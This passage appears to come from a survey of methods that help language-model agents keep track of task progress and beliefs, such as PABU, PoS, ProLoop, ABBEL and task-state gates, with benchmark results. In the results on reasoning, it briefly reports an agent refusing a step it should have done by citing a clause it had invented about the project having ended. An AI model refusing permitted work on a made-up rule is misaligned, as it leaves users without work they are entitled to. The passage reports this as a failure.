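| Attempted actions | Go to drawer 1; go to and open cabinets 1, 2 and 3 |
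| Available actions | Close cabinet 3, take the dish sponge, go to the fridge, go to the dining table, and so on |

The model then writes three things in a fixed order, all in one call. First it decides whether to save the latest observation. The model saves nothing here, because a dish sponge doesn't matter for this task. Next it states the stage, which is still "find the knife". Finally it picks an action, which is to go to the dining table. This order lets the model use what it has seen to determine the stage, and then use the stage to choose what to do next.

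If the belief contained only the request and the stage, the agent could keep repeating the same actions. The belief would be the same before opening cabinet 1, after opening it, and after finding nothing in cabinet 2, so if "open cabinet 1" was the most likely action the first time, it may well be the most likely action again. The list of attempted actions breaks this loop. A small model trained without the list had an ALFWorld success rate of 75.0%, compared with 89.5% for the same model with the full belief, and took almost three more steps per task.

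A stage description can also include a count. For tasks with two objects of the same kind, Jiang and colleagues use labels such as "find the book (1 of 2)" and "find the book (2 of 2)". With labels like these, an agent could tell apart the identical views in the mug errand, because storing the blue mug changes the stage from "find the mug (1 of 2)" to "find the mug (2 of 2)".

However, the list of attempted actions covers only one stage. If the agent finds cabinet 1 empty while looking for the first mug, that visit is no longer on the list when it looks for the second. The agent may then search cabinet 1 again unless it saved the observation.

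### Making training labels from successful runs

Jiang and colleagues train the model on recorded runs that ended in success. Such runs usually contain wasted steps, and a model that imitates every action also learns to waste steps. They therefore label each run in three ways:

- They mark the critical actions, without which the run would have failed. For ALFWorld, the language model Llama-3.3-70B selects these.
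- They attach a stage description to each critical action. "Go to desk 1" might be labelled "find the book (1 of 2)".
- They mark the observations that the agent will need later, which teaches the model what to save.

The researchers check the critical actions against the environment. They then train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(l_i, p_i, a_i^{*} \mid b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the belief at step $i$, $l_i$ is the decision whether to save the observation, $p_i$ is the stage, and $a_i^{*}$ is the action that the model should learn to take. If the recorded agent took a critical action at that step, $a_i^{*}$ is the same action. If it wasted the step, $a_i^{*}$ is the next critical action in the run. The model thus sees the situations that arise after a detour but learns to get back on course.

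The substitute actions rely on hindsight. If the recorded agent opened cabinet 1, found nothing, and then found the mug in cabinet 2, the label at the start becomes "go to cabinet 2", even though nothing the agent had seen by then suggested the mug was there. Over many runs, the model could learn where ALFWorld tends to put mugs, which would save steps in ALFWorld but might not help in a kitchen where mugs are kept elsewhere.

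### Results on AgentGym

Jiang and colleagues evaluated PABU on eight environments from AgentGym, a suite that includes both training runs and tests. The environments are ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextCraft, BabyAI (in which the agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms), a maze, the word game Wordle, and two sets of questions that the agent answers by querying weather and film databases. The best earlier model was ATLAS, which learns from a selected 30% of the actions in the training runs and keeps the full history in its prompt. PABU and ATLAS both have 8 billion parameters.

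| Environment | ATLAS success (%) | PABU success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 42.0 | 85.5 |
| TextCraft | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| BabyAI | 81.0 | 94.4 |
| Maze | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| Wordle | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Weather | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| Film | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| Overall | 65.4 | 81.0 |

PABU's overall success rate was 81.0%, 15.6 points higher than ATLAS's. ATLAS has no published step counts, but PABU averaged 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, an earlier model with a success rate of 60.8%. PABU still reached 78.2% when built on AgentEvol's base model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a newer base model doesn't explain its lead.

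Most of PABU's lead over ATLAS comes from ScienceWorld, where its success rate was twice as high. Without ScienceWorld, the unweighted average score is 67.4% for PABU and 65.1% for ATLAS. The overall figures look better for PABU because they appear to give more weight to environments with more test tasks.

The stage description may not be the main reason for the ScienceWorld result either. With a 1-billion-parameter model, removing the list of available actions lowered PABU's success on ScienceWorld from 76.5% to 34.5%, which is below ATLAS. ScienceWorld accepts different commands in different situations, so a list of the currently available ones is very useful. Removing saved observations made no difference in ScienceWorld, but it lowered success in Wordle from 40% to 4%, because the agent needs the results of its earlier guesses.

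### Better training or a shorter memory

PABU changes both what the model learns to do and what it reads. Jiang and colleagues separated these changes by training a 1-billion-parameter model in four ways, using only ALFWorld.

| Actions the model learns | What it reads | Success (%) | Steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action in successful runs | Full history | 48.5 | 14.5 | 1.67 million |
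| Only critical actions | Full history | 80.5 | 11.9 | 1.39 million |
| Critical actions, also as substitutes for wasted ones | Full history | 84.5 | 8.2 | 1.02 million |
| The same | Compact belief | 90.0 | 8.1 | 0.50 million |

The success rate rose by 41.5 points, 36 of which came while the model was still reading its full history. Progress mattered mainly as a way to choose which actions the model should imitate. Replacing the history with the compact belief added the other 5.5 points and halved the input tokens. The model wrote about 70% more output tokens because it had to state what to save and which stage it was in, but total token use still fell by half.

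A compact record therefore seems more useful for shortening the input than for improving decisions, and a test with a much stronger model supports this. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna without training it. For each type of task, they searched for a short Python program to update a record after every step, and the agent read this record instead of its history. On 254 ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks not used in the search, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the record and 80.2% with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The record shortened the input by up to 71%.

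The record saves more tokens as the task gets longer. In a BabyAI task with up to 576 steps, the prompt with the full history reached 27,500 tokens, while the prompt with the record stayed at about 250.

Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the record from the agent to find out which ones it needed. Hiding the fields about progress lowered the success rate by 36.1 points, the largest drop of any group. Hiding the list of searched places lowered it by 29.1 points, while hiding the agent's current location lowered it by only 5.2. In tasks that involved cleaning an object, the agent's success rate fell from 73% to 4% when it could not see which objects were already clean. It found the object, picked it up, and washed it repeatedly until it ran out of steps.

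The search found no such shortcut for the ALFWorld tasks with two objects of the same kind. The best program it produced kept the last 40 actions and observations, which saved only 7% of the input. A better record may exist, since the search tried a limited number of programs. But the agent has to tell the first object from the second in these tasks, so the program would have needed to produce something like PABU's "1 of 2" labels.

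### Deciding when a stage is finished

HiAgent and PABU both rely on the model to recognise the end of a stage. If the model moves on too early, it leaves work undone, and the history that could reveal the mistake may already be gone. If it moves on too late, it wastes steps or repeats an action it should take only once.

*ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Qwen3-14B, an open model, judges from its recent history whether a stage of an ALFWorld task is complete. The model moved on at the right step in 68.7% of cases, too early in 16.1% and too late in 11.9%. In the remaining 3.3%, it never moved on.

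ProLoop leaves this decision to a separate monitor. At the start of a stage, a language model turns the description into a list of conditions. "Heat the mug", for example, requires the mug to be hot. After each action, a program updates a record of the kitchen, and a small trained classifier compares every condition with that record:

- If the record supports every condition, the stage is complete and the agent moves on.
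- If the record contradicts a condition, or the game has rejected the last action, the agent receives a prompt to correct its course.
- In all other cases, such as when the mug's temperature is still unknown, the agent carries on.

With the monitor, 98.7% of the transitions came at the right step and none came too early. The success rate was 96.5%, compared with 85.1% without the monitor and its corrections. ALFWorld suits this approach because the agent can read what has changed directly from the environment's replies. On a physical robot, a vision-language model has to fill in the record from camera images.

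### When something undoes a finished stage

Some tasks require the agent to undo its own work. To change a tyre in Tyreworld, the agent opens the boot, loosens the nuts and jacks up the car, and must later lower the car, tighten the nuts and close the boot. HiAgent made its largest gain on Tyreworld. It treats each reversal as a subgoal with its own summary, so "boot closed" appears below "boot open" and the order shows which is current.

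Unplanned reversals are harder. Suppose the agent has stored the blue mug and is looking for the white one. Meanwhile, a flatmate takes the blue mug out of cabinet 4, drinks from it and leaves it on the table. The agent then finds a dirty blue mug.

A PABU agent could easily get this wrong. Its stage is "find the mug (2 of 2)", and it has found a mug. Unless it saved an observation about which mug it stored, it may wash the blue mug again, put it back in cabinet 4 and conclude that both mugs are in place. Training does little to prevent this, because the labels in the training runs only move forward from one stage to the next, so the agent gets no practice in going back. HiAgent would still have a line recording that the blue mug is in cabinet 4, so the model could notice the conflict. ProLoop would update the mug's location in its record, but its monitor checks only the conditions of the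 current stage.

The programs from Chittepu and colleagues show two ways of storing the end of a stage. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the stage's conditions hold at time $t$ according to the record, and 0 otherwise. A program can set the stage's status $d_t$ in either of these ways:

$$d_t = \max(d_{t-1}, c_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_t = c_t.$$

Under the first rule, a stage that was once complete stays complete. The program for cleaning tasks uses this rule and sets a "done" flag when a clean object reaches its destination. Under the second rule, the program recomputes the status at every step. The program for cooling tasks does this while the agent is holding the object. The agent should put the object away if the record shows that it is cold, and cool it again if it has become warm.

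Working out the status afresh suits the mugs, because the user wants them to be in the cabinet at the end. It would work badly for ordering a mug online. The order has been placed even if the parcel hasn't arrived, so an agent that checked only for the parcel would keep ordering mugs until one came. Working out the status may also require facts from the past. The web agent that kept taking 10% off a price couldn't have told from the current price alone that it had already applied the discount. It also needed the original price, which a compact record might leave out.

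Common measures of progress can hide reversals too. The progress rate that Zou and colleagues use is the highest share of steps that the agent had completed at any point in the run. If an agent stores one of two mugs and then takes it out again, its score stays at 50%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) instead calculates progress after every step as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_{k,t},$$

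where $m$ is the number of subgoals and $z_{k,t}$ is 1 if the reviewer can verify subgoal $k$ after step $t$. By this measure, progress falls when the agent leaves a correct state or overwrites a valid entry.

Even if the agent notices that it has to reopen a stage, it may have discarded the details it needs. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who books hotel A for $200 and asks the agent to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. Hotel B later drops to $160, but cancelling hotel A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. The fee seemed unimportant once the booking was complete, so a summary such as "hotel A booked" might leave it out, and switching would then look sensible to the agent.

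FlowState keeps old records and the original tool results outside the prompt and gives the agent an index for opening them. Li and colleagues compared FlowState with ZipAct, which replaces the history with a short record that the agent keeps updating. On group travel plans, where later requests depend on earlier ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.4% of the available partial credit with its full history, 25.2% with ZipAct and 91.9% with FlowState. FlowState used 44% fewer tokens than the full history. But complete success was rare with every method, and FlowState fully solved fewer than 1% of the travel tasks.

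## Keeping and checking an explicit estimate of the world

A stage label such as "find the mug (2 of 2)" leaves out most of the kitchen's state, including where the blue mug is now. Some trackers therefore record which objects in the environment matter, what condition they are in and how they relate to one another. A language model updates this record as the agent acts, and the agent uses it to choose its next action. The state line in StateAct is a very small record of this kind.

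*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that keeps a record of the world for a robot arm. With one prompt, the model reads the record and writes code to move the arm, and with another it updates the record afterwards. In one test, the robot can't see which blocks are dirty, and a clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one. If the robot puts a dirty cyan block on a clean yellow block, the record should then list both as dirty. In this test, Statler handled 15 of 23 requests that depended on earlier steps, while a similar agent without a record handled 1 of 20. The model sometimes made up entries, such as the cleanliness of a block that no one had described.

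*LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) let the model add new objects and properties to the record as it encountered them. The model also wrote a summary of past actions, including a guess at why any recent action had failed. The robot couldn't open a microwave while it was holding food, and the entry "food: in hand" helped it work out why. On long tasks in simulated homes, the record raised GPT-4's success rate from about 9% to 77%. The rate was 65% without the object entries and 14% without the summary.

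The format of the record matters too. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared several formats on puzzles and grid worlds, using open models. Plain language was the most reliable, while formats like JSON mainly helped models that were already good at code. Having the model draw a text map of its surroundings helped more consistently than giving it an image. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning required to draw the map, which fits the evidence that fresh reasoning helps more than a table of facts.

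### Acting from a written belief

An LLM-State agent estimates the record again from all its past actions at every update. This stops an old mistake from carrying forward, but the list of actions keeps growing. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, remove the history altogether. At each step, the model first rewrites its belief and then chooses an action from the new belief alone:

$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, b_t),$$

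where $q$ is the task's instructions. The exact belief update in a POMDP has the same inputs, but an ABBEL agent writes a few sentences instead of computing probabilities, and nothing guarantees that they are right.

Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on six games in which the player finds something out by asking or guessing, with 40 rounds of each game. In most of the games, Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with its belief as with its full history. It did much better with its belief in a murder mystery, because with the full history it tended to keep collecting clues until it had no turns left to name the culprit. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 generally did worse without their history. They had particular trouble writing adequate beliefs in the murder mystery and a customer-service game, where the replies are free text and it is harder to tell what will matter later.

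In another version, the model wrote a belief and also kept its history. It rarely did better than with the history alone, and sometimes did much worse. So the main benefit of the written belief in these games was a shorter prompt.

An agent can also keep an error in its belief after seeing evidence against it. In a game of Mastermind, DeepSeek R1 had to find the code 4518. After four guesses, its belief correctly limited the code to 12 possibilities, all starting with 45 and ending with one digit from {1, 2, 3} and one from {7, 8}, in either order. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were right and in the right place, and that the fourth was not in the code. Only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit that reply.

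While updating its belief, however, the model falsely recalled feedback on a guess it had never made. It concluded that the 7 must be last, so its new belief listed only 4527 and 4537. If it now guesses 4527, the game will report two correct digits, which neither remaining code allows. The agent can then tell that something is wrong, but its belief doesn't show where the mistake came from. An agent with the full history could check its old guesses and work out the possible codes again.

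An ABBEL agent can also get stuck when it learns nothing. If it asks a customer a question and the customer isn't sure, the agent may leave its belief unchanged and ask the same question again. PABU's list of attempted actions prevents this kind of loop.

A short belief is also harder to audit than a long one. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", both reasoning models had incorrect beliefs after 15 questions. DeepSeek R1's belief described a strapless bridal top and gave little indication of how the model had reached that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief pointed to a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo, but it listed 15 separate facts, so a reader could see that "it has short sleeves" was one of the causes of the error. However, that list grew with every question, which ABBEL is supposed to avoid.

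### Training a model to keep better beliefs

Lidayan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to write better beliefs. In a game where the model had to find a three-character lock combination, a program computed which characters were still possible in each position and rewarded the model when its belief matched. Grading stopped at the first wrong belief in a game, so that the model wasn't penalised repeatedly for one mistake.

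A model trained with its full history made an average of 9.7 wrong guesses per game. Models that kept only a belief averaged 10.8 when the reward depended only on the result of the game, and 9.0 when it also depended on the belief. The model rewarded for both needed 60% less memory than the one with the full history.

Most tasks don't come with a program that can compute the correct belief. For a coding task in which the agent can question a user, Lidayan and colleagues instead rewarded the model for writing beliefs from which it could reconstruct the user's latest reply. This raised the share of tests that its code passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, below the 51.9% it reached with the full history. None of these tasks lasted more than 20 steps, so they don't show how accurate beliefs remain over hundreds of updates.

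### Checking each update

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues check the belief while the agent works, without training the model. Their framework is called PoS, short for "progression of states", and its belief has four parts:

$$B_t = (W_t, G, \Delta_t^E, \Delta_t^A).$$

$W_t$ is the estimated world state and $G$ is the goal. The epistemic gaps, $\Delta_t^E$, are what the agent still has to find out, and the achievement gaps, $\Delta_t^A$, are what it still has to bring about. Suppose that in the mug errand the agent found only the blue mug in cabinet 1, and has washed and stored it. Its belief could then be:

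| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| World state | The blue mug is clean and in cabinet 4; cabinet 1 is empty; the white mug is dirty and in cabinet 2 or 3 |
| Goal | Two clean mugs in cabinet 4 |
| Epistemic gap | Which cabinet holds the white mug |
| Achievement gaps | The white mug is not clean; the white mug is not in cabinet 4 |

The world state consists of entities, their conditions and the relations between them. For each condition or relation, the agent records the source, a level of confidence and, where possible, the evidence. It leaves out anything that can't affect the task. The agent then picks one gap and normally works on it until it is closed, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth between unfinished jobs.

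After each action, the agent drafts a new belief. A component called the Belief Sentinel checks the draft for contradictions, both within the draft and with the evidence, and reports any it finds. The agent revises the draft before using it.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a belief that lists a microwave as both open and closed when a robot is about to put a mug inside. This could happen if the agent noted that the door was closed, opened it, and added "open" without deleting "closed". An agent that relied on the old entry would waste a step trying to open a door that was already open. If the newer entry were wrong instead, the agent would try to put the mug through a closed door. The Sentinel reports the conflict, and the agent checks which entry the evidence supports. If the latest reply from the environment confirms that the door is open, the agent deletes "closed".

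The Sentinel also checks for errors that don't contradict anything else in the belief. For example, if the agent opened the microwave door but recorded only "closed", the entry would conflict with the latest observation. But if a flatmate closes the microwave while the agent is in another room, "open" still agrees with everything the agent has seen and passes the check. The Sentinel also uses the same language model that drafted the belief, so it may make the same mistakes.

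### Detecting and repairing stalled progress

An agent with an accurate belief can still get nowhere. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping and look for it over the last eight updates, using three measures:

- $P_X$ is the share of gaps of type $X$ at the start of the window that stayed open throughout it. The type is either epistemic ($E$) or achievement ($A$).
- $S_t$ is the share of updates that brought no progress. In tasks such as household chores, the Sentinel judges this.
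- $R_t$ measures how often the part of the world state relevant to the current gap returned to what it was one to four steps earlier.

PoS combines them into a health score,

$$H_t = 1 - \max_{X \in \{E, A\}} \big[ P_X \max(S_t, R_t) \big],$$

and intervenes when the score is 0.25 or lower.

Suppose the agent keeps checking empty cabinets for the white mug. Its only epistemic gap is the mug's location, which stayed unknown the whole time, so $P_E = 1$. If six of the eight updates brought no progress and the belief repeated no more often than that, then $S_t = 0.75$ and $H_t = 0.25$, and PoS intervenes. In a larger kitchen, another agent might open eight new cabinets without finding the mug. Its gap has stayed open just as long, but each search has ruled out a place. If the Sentinel counts every search as progress and the belief doesn't repeat, then $H_t = 1$ and PoS does not intervene.

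The formula also makes PoS slow to react when the agent has recently closed a gap. PoS intervenes only if $P_X$ is at least 0.75, so if the agent had two gaps of each type and closed one of each early in the window, PoS would not intervene even if every later step in that window was useless.

When it does intervene, PoS gives the agent an instruction that depends on how it is stuck. The kitchen examples are added here.

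| Pattern | In the kitchen | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Static: the world state barely changes | The agent keeps examining the same empty cabinet | Don't repeat the action that isn't working |
| Cycle: the agent keeps returning to an earlier state | It takes the blue mug out and puts it back | Break the repeated sequence |
| Drift: things change, but not in ways that help close the current gap | It rearranges the plates | Return to the current gap |

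PoS also gives the agent an instruction that depends on the type of gap. If the agent lacks information, it must look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining possibilities. If it needs to achieve something, it must make a change that matters for the task.

In one case, an agent using the model Kimi-K3 had to find out why a computer system's inventory service was slow. It couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for a database or busy with its own processing, and further searches of the logs didn't help. PoS found a static pattern with an epistemic gap and told the agent to look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, which had risen during the incident. It then correctly reported that the service was under memory pressure. Luo and colleagues point out that the processor data alone didn't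 prove this diagnosis.

### How much the belief and the checks helped

Luo and colleagues compared PoS with ReAct agents that kept their full history, and with several other methods. LongHorizon-Harness, which keeps an audited record of requirements and results, was the strongest of the others on ALFWorld. The success rates on its 134 test tasks were:

| Method | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
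|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.69 | 81.34 | 93.28 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 72.39 | 91.79 | 95.52 |
| PoS | 88.81 | 94.03 | 97.01 |
| PoS without the consistency check | 73.88 | 91.79 | 94.78 |
| PoS without trapping detection and recovery | 73.13 | 88.81 | 92.54 |

Compared with the full history, PoS reduced the number of failed tasks from 50 to 15 with Qwen3.7-Plus, from 25 to 8 with Kimi-K3 and from 9 to 4 with GLM-5.3, so it removed more than half of the failures with every model. The gain in tasks solved shrinks as the baseline approaches 100%, partly because fewer failures are left to fix. With GLM-5.3, PoS solved only two more tasks than LongHorizon-Harness, which could easily be due to chance.

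Most of Qwen3.7-Plus's improvement came in tasks where the agent has to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. It solved 43% of these with its full history and 81% with PoS. With its full history, it already solved 93% of the tasks that only require putting one or two objects somewhere.

On ALFWorld, removing the consistency check lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's score by 14.93 points, and removing trapping detection and recovery lowered it by 15.68. GLM-5.3 solved one fewer task using PoS without trapping detection than using the plain history.

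The consistency check made much less difference on ClinDiag, in which the agent questions a simulated source about a patient and then gives a diagnosis. Removing the check lowered the score by at most 0.66 points, while removing trapping detection lowered it by 2.65 to 3.97. One likely reason is that the agent's questions don't change the patient's condition, so there are fewer outdated entries to correct. The agent can still keep asking questions that don't narrow down the diagnosis.

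PoS also did best on RCA-100, a set of 103 computer-system failures like the inventory case. The agent has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Compared with using the full history, PoS raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 to 17 percentage points, mostly because the agents identified the type of fault more often. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent found the right component slightly less often than it did with the full history.

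### When the environment gets larger

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a growing history. *LOCA-bench* (2026) deals with this by keeping the task the same and enlarging the environment. An agent might have to find slow-selling products in a small shop and then in a much larger one. Luo and colleagues used 15 office and business tasks with environment descriptions of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), making 525 cases in total.

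| Method | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.62 | 69.71 | 62.86 |
| ACON (compresses old history) | 49.90 | 70.86 | 65.90 |
| PACE (shortens history that seems less relevant) | 17.33 | 41.52 | 38.29 |
| HiAgent (summarises finished subgoals) | 24.57 | 49.52 | 45.90 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 52.57 | 67.62 | 64.38 |
| PoS | 56.38 | 74.29 | 70.86 |
| PoS without the consistency check | 44.57 | 67.43 | 62.67 |
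| PoS without trapping detection and recovery | 48.19 | 69.52 | 65.71 |

HiAgent scored 17 to 20 points lower than keeping the full history, and PACE scored 25 to 28 points lower. LongHorizon-Harness also scored slightly lower with Kimi-K3. Luo and colleagues suggest that current models handle long prompts well enough that losing information can hurt performance more than removing clutter helps it.

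Some of these methods may have done worse than they would have in their original form. Luo and colleagues rebuilt PACE from its published description because they couldn't access its code, and they moved HiAgent from another test suite. They also left out the part of ACON that uses failed runs to learn how to compress.

PoS had the highest score with every model, but its lead depended on the consistency check. Without the check, PoS still kept a belief and still detected and repaired stalled progress, but it did about as well as the full history. With Qwen3.7-Plus it scored only one point higher, and with the other two models it scored slightly lower.

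Most methods got worse as the environment grew, but PoS was broadly stable from 96,000 tokens upwards. At 256,000 tokens, it led the best alternative by 10.67 to 16 percentage points, or 8 to 12 of the 75 cases at that size. PoS still succeeded on only 36% to 41% of tasks that required changing records in an online system, where the agent has to use the tools correctly as well as know what to change.

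### The cost of maintaining a belief

PoS uses many tokens because a model has to update and check the belief after every action. Luo and colleagues measured this token use with Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100. The last four columns give thousands of tokens per case, counting everything the model read or wrote.

| Method | Fully correct (%) | Acting | Updating the belief | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
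| Full history | 24.27 | 356 | 0 | 0 | 356 |
| PoS | 38.83 | 281 | 697 | 822 | 1,800 |
| PoS without the consistency check | 31.07 | 300 | 733 | 125 | 1,159 |
| PoS without trapping detection and recovery | 33.98 | 327 | 657 | 649 | 1,634 |

PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as using the full history. Its action-choosing part used 21% fewer tokens than the full history did, but updating and checking the belief accounted for 84% of PoS's total. Removing the consistency check saved about a third of the tokens but lowered the score by 7.76 points.

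The comparison doesn't include a plain agent with the same token budget. Five times the tokens would be enough to run the full-history agent five times and take the most common answer, which might produce some of the same improvement, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the belief and how much from the extra computation.

A belief can also save tokens if the agent keeps it short and doesn't check it. After five steps, DeepSeek R1 used fewer tokens per step with ABBEL than with its full history in most games. But total use went up in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, because although the agent acted from a summary of at most 25 tokens, the call that wrote each summary read the full history. Kumar and colleagues showed that an ordinary program can update the record without calling a model in an environment as regular as ALFWorld, but someone has to write the program's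 rules.

### Keeping several possible explanations

A consistency check is of limited use when the evidence fits more than one explanation. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that repeatedly fails to respond. An agent that records "the service is down" may stop using it and never find out that the service was only limiting the number of requests. The paper's system, BeliefMem, can store both explanations, each with a score, and shows them to the agent together.

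When new evidence supports an explanation, BeliefMem raises its score $p$ by a rule called noisy-OR:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\; 0.99\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's estimate of how strong the evidence is. If "the service is down" has a score of 0.7 and another failure supports it with strength 0.5, its score rises to $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. The cap of 0.99 means that the agent never treats an explanation as certain. If new evidence supports a competing explanation, the old one drops to 0.25.

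These scores are not strictly a belief state, because they don't have to add up to one and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. The rule also treats every observation as separate evidence, so five failures in one minute each raise the score, even though they probably have the same cause. But a single contrary observation lowers the score to 0.25, whether it was 0.7 or 0.99 before.

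On ALFWorld, an agent using Qwen3-Next-80B solved 59.9% of the tasks with BeliefMem and 54.0% with ReadAgent, the next best memory system. An agent that saw only its current observation solved 22.4%. Replacing BeliefMem's scored explanations with single conclusions reduced its result to 28.7%. ReadAgent did much better without keeping such scores, so the drop is probably not due only to losing the record of uncertainty.

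Liao and colleagues also planted false conclusions in the agent's memory and then gave it both reliable and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected almost twice as many false conclusions as a memory that stored only one explanation for each fact, taking an average of 4.75 steps.

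## Showing the task record, giving instructions from it, or enforcing it

An accurate record doesn't help much if the agent acts against it. In the file-lock task, agents shown a correct table of the locks still tried to move locked files. Besides displaying a reliable record, a program can work out what the record implies for the current request and tell the agent, or it can block the actions that the record rules out.

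Zhang and colleagues compared these options on the same tasks. Their agent runs an office project, such as buying equipment, for a user who sends 44 messages. Most requests are straightforward, but the user twice asks for a step too early, twice brings up a finished step again, once asks about a cancelled step, and once orders a step to be repeated. Every request has a new work-order number. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's completion code and the work-order number. Zhang and colleagues call this line a booking. The task record is their task-state machine.

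| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The project plan and the conversation so far |
| Checklist | The transcript, plus an exact list of every step's status with each message |
| Self-written ledger | The transcript, plus a status list that the agent keeps itself and nobody checks |
| Instruction | The transcript, plus one line about the requested step, such as "already DONE. Do not redo it" |
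| Gate | The instruction, plus a program that refuses bookings of blocked, cancelled or finished steps |

The checklist is always right because it comes from the program that generated the project. The instruction and the gate rely on the agent's own model to extract the steps and prerequisites from the plan, and then to identify which step the user means in each request. A mistake at either stage produces a wrong instruction.

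### A finished step comes up again

The plan for one ten-step project required the agent, Qwen3-235B, to perform each step once and, unless the user explicitly ordered a redo, only to confirm finished work. The agent obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance, giving a new work-order number but not telling it to redo anything.

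With only the transcript, the agent booked the certificate again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but then booked it again. With the instruction, it replied that the work was complete under the first order number and booked nothing. The agent behind the gate didn't try to book it again either, so the gate never had to block a booking.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 moments like this one, changing one part of the prompt each time. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions at the top of the prompt.

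| Change to the prompt | Replies that booked the finished step again (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Checklist in the user's message | 10 |
| Checklist in the system prompt | 21 |
| Instruction in the user's message | 1 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 9 |
| The agent's own earlier booking, reworded as prose | 36 |
| The agent's own earlier booking, deleted | 79 |

When the agent repeated a step under the original prompt, it usually didn't mention that the step was already done. It named the step, checked that the prerequisites were complete, and booked it without checking whether it was still needed. The last two rows suggest that the agent recognised finished work mainly from its own earlier booking line.

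The instruction's position also affected results over whole projects. When Zhang and colleagues moved it from the user's message to the system prompt, the share of ten-step projects without a mistake fell from 84% to 39%.

### Results with and without reasoning

The main measure is strict success, the share of projects in which the agent executes every eligible request exactly once and makes none of the six errors. The 15-step projects in the table also have more prerequisites per step. Each figure is a percentage of 128 projects.

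| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning: 10 steps | 15 steps | Qwen3-235B, reasoning: 10 steps | 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning: 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38 | 50 | 80 | 63 | 25 | 32 |
| Checklist | 55 | 59 | 80 | 88 | 32 | 36 |
| Self-written ledger | 70 | 79 | – | – | – | – |
| Instruction | 84 | 87 | 88 | 95 | 68 | 75 |
| Gate | 98 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 97 |

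Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects rose from 38% with the transcript to 55% with the checklist, 84% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. The last figure mostly measures the accuracy of the program's record rather than the model's ability, since a trivial agent that booked every request would score 99% behind the same gate.

Reasoning before each reply made much of this help unnecessary. It raised the transcript score on ten-step projects from 38% to 80%, and adding the checklist then made no difference. On 15-step projects, the checklist still added 25 points. When the model reasoned, the differences between the instruction and the gate could be due to chance. Reasoning also introduced a few errors. In some projects with an earlier version of the plan, the agent refused a step it should have carried out, citing a clause it had invented about the project having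 ended.

That earlier version didn't state that each step should happen only once, and without this rule reasoning barely helped (27% without reasoning and 29% with it). It isn't clear that this was a failure to keep track, because a user who sends a new order number for finished work may well want the work done again. When Zhang and colleagues added the rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded on all 32 projects, up from 16, using only the transcript. A strong model that reasons and has a clear rule may therefore need no other help on projects of this size.

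The main score also makes the checklist look worse than it is. Agents sometimes wrote a booking line inside a refusal, for example after explaining that a step was cancelled. The score counts this as carrying out the step. If we don't count those lines, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scores 50% with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. The gap between the checklist and the gate shrinks from 43 points to 19.

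A version with real tools avoids this ambiguity, because the agent has to call a tool to carry out a step. The same model scored 34%, 62%, 96% and 98% on 50 projects. With the checklist, it repeated finished steps only twice, compared with 39 times with the transcript. Its main remaining problem was carrying out steps before their prerequisites were complete, which it did for 20 steps.

### The agent's own ledger

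In the ledger condition, the agent writes a line whenever a step's status changes, and a program shows it the resulting list at every turn. The list can contain errors, because the agent can write anything in it. The ledger still beat the checklist, which is never wrong, by 15 points on the ten-step projects and 20 points on the longer ones.

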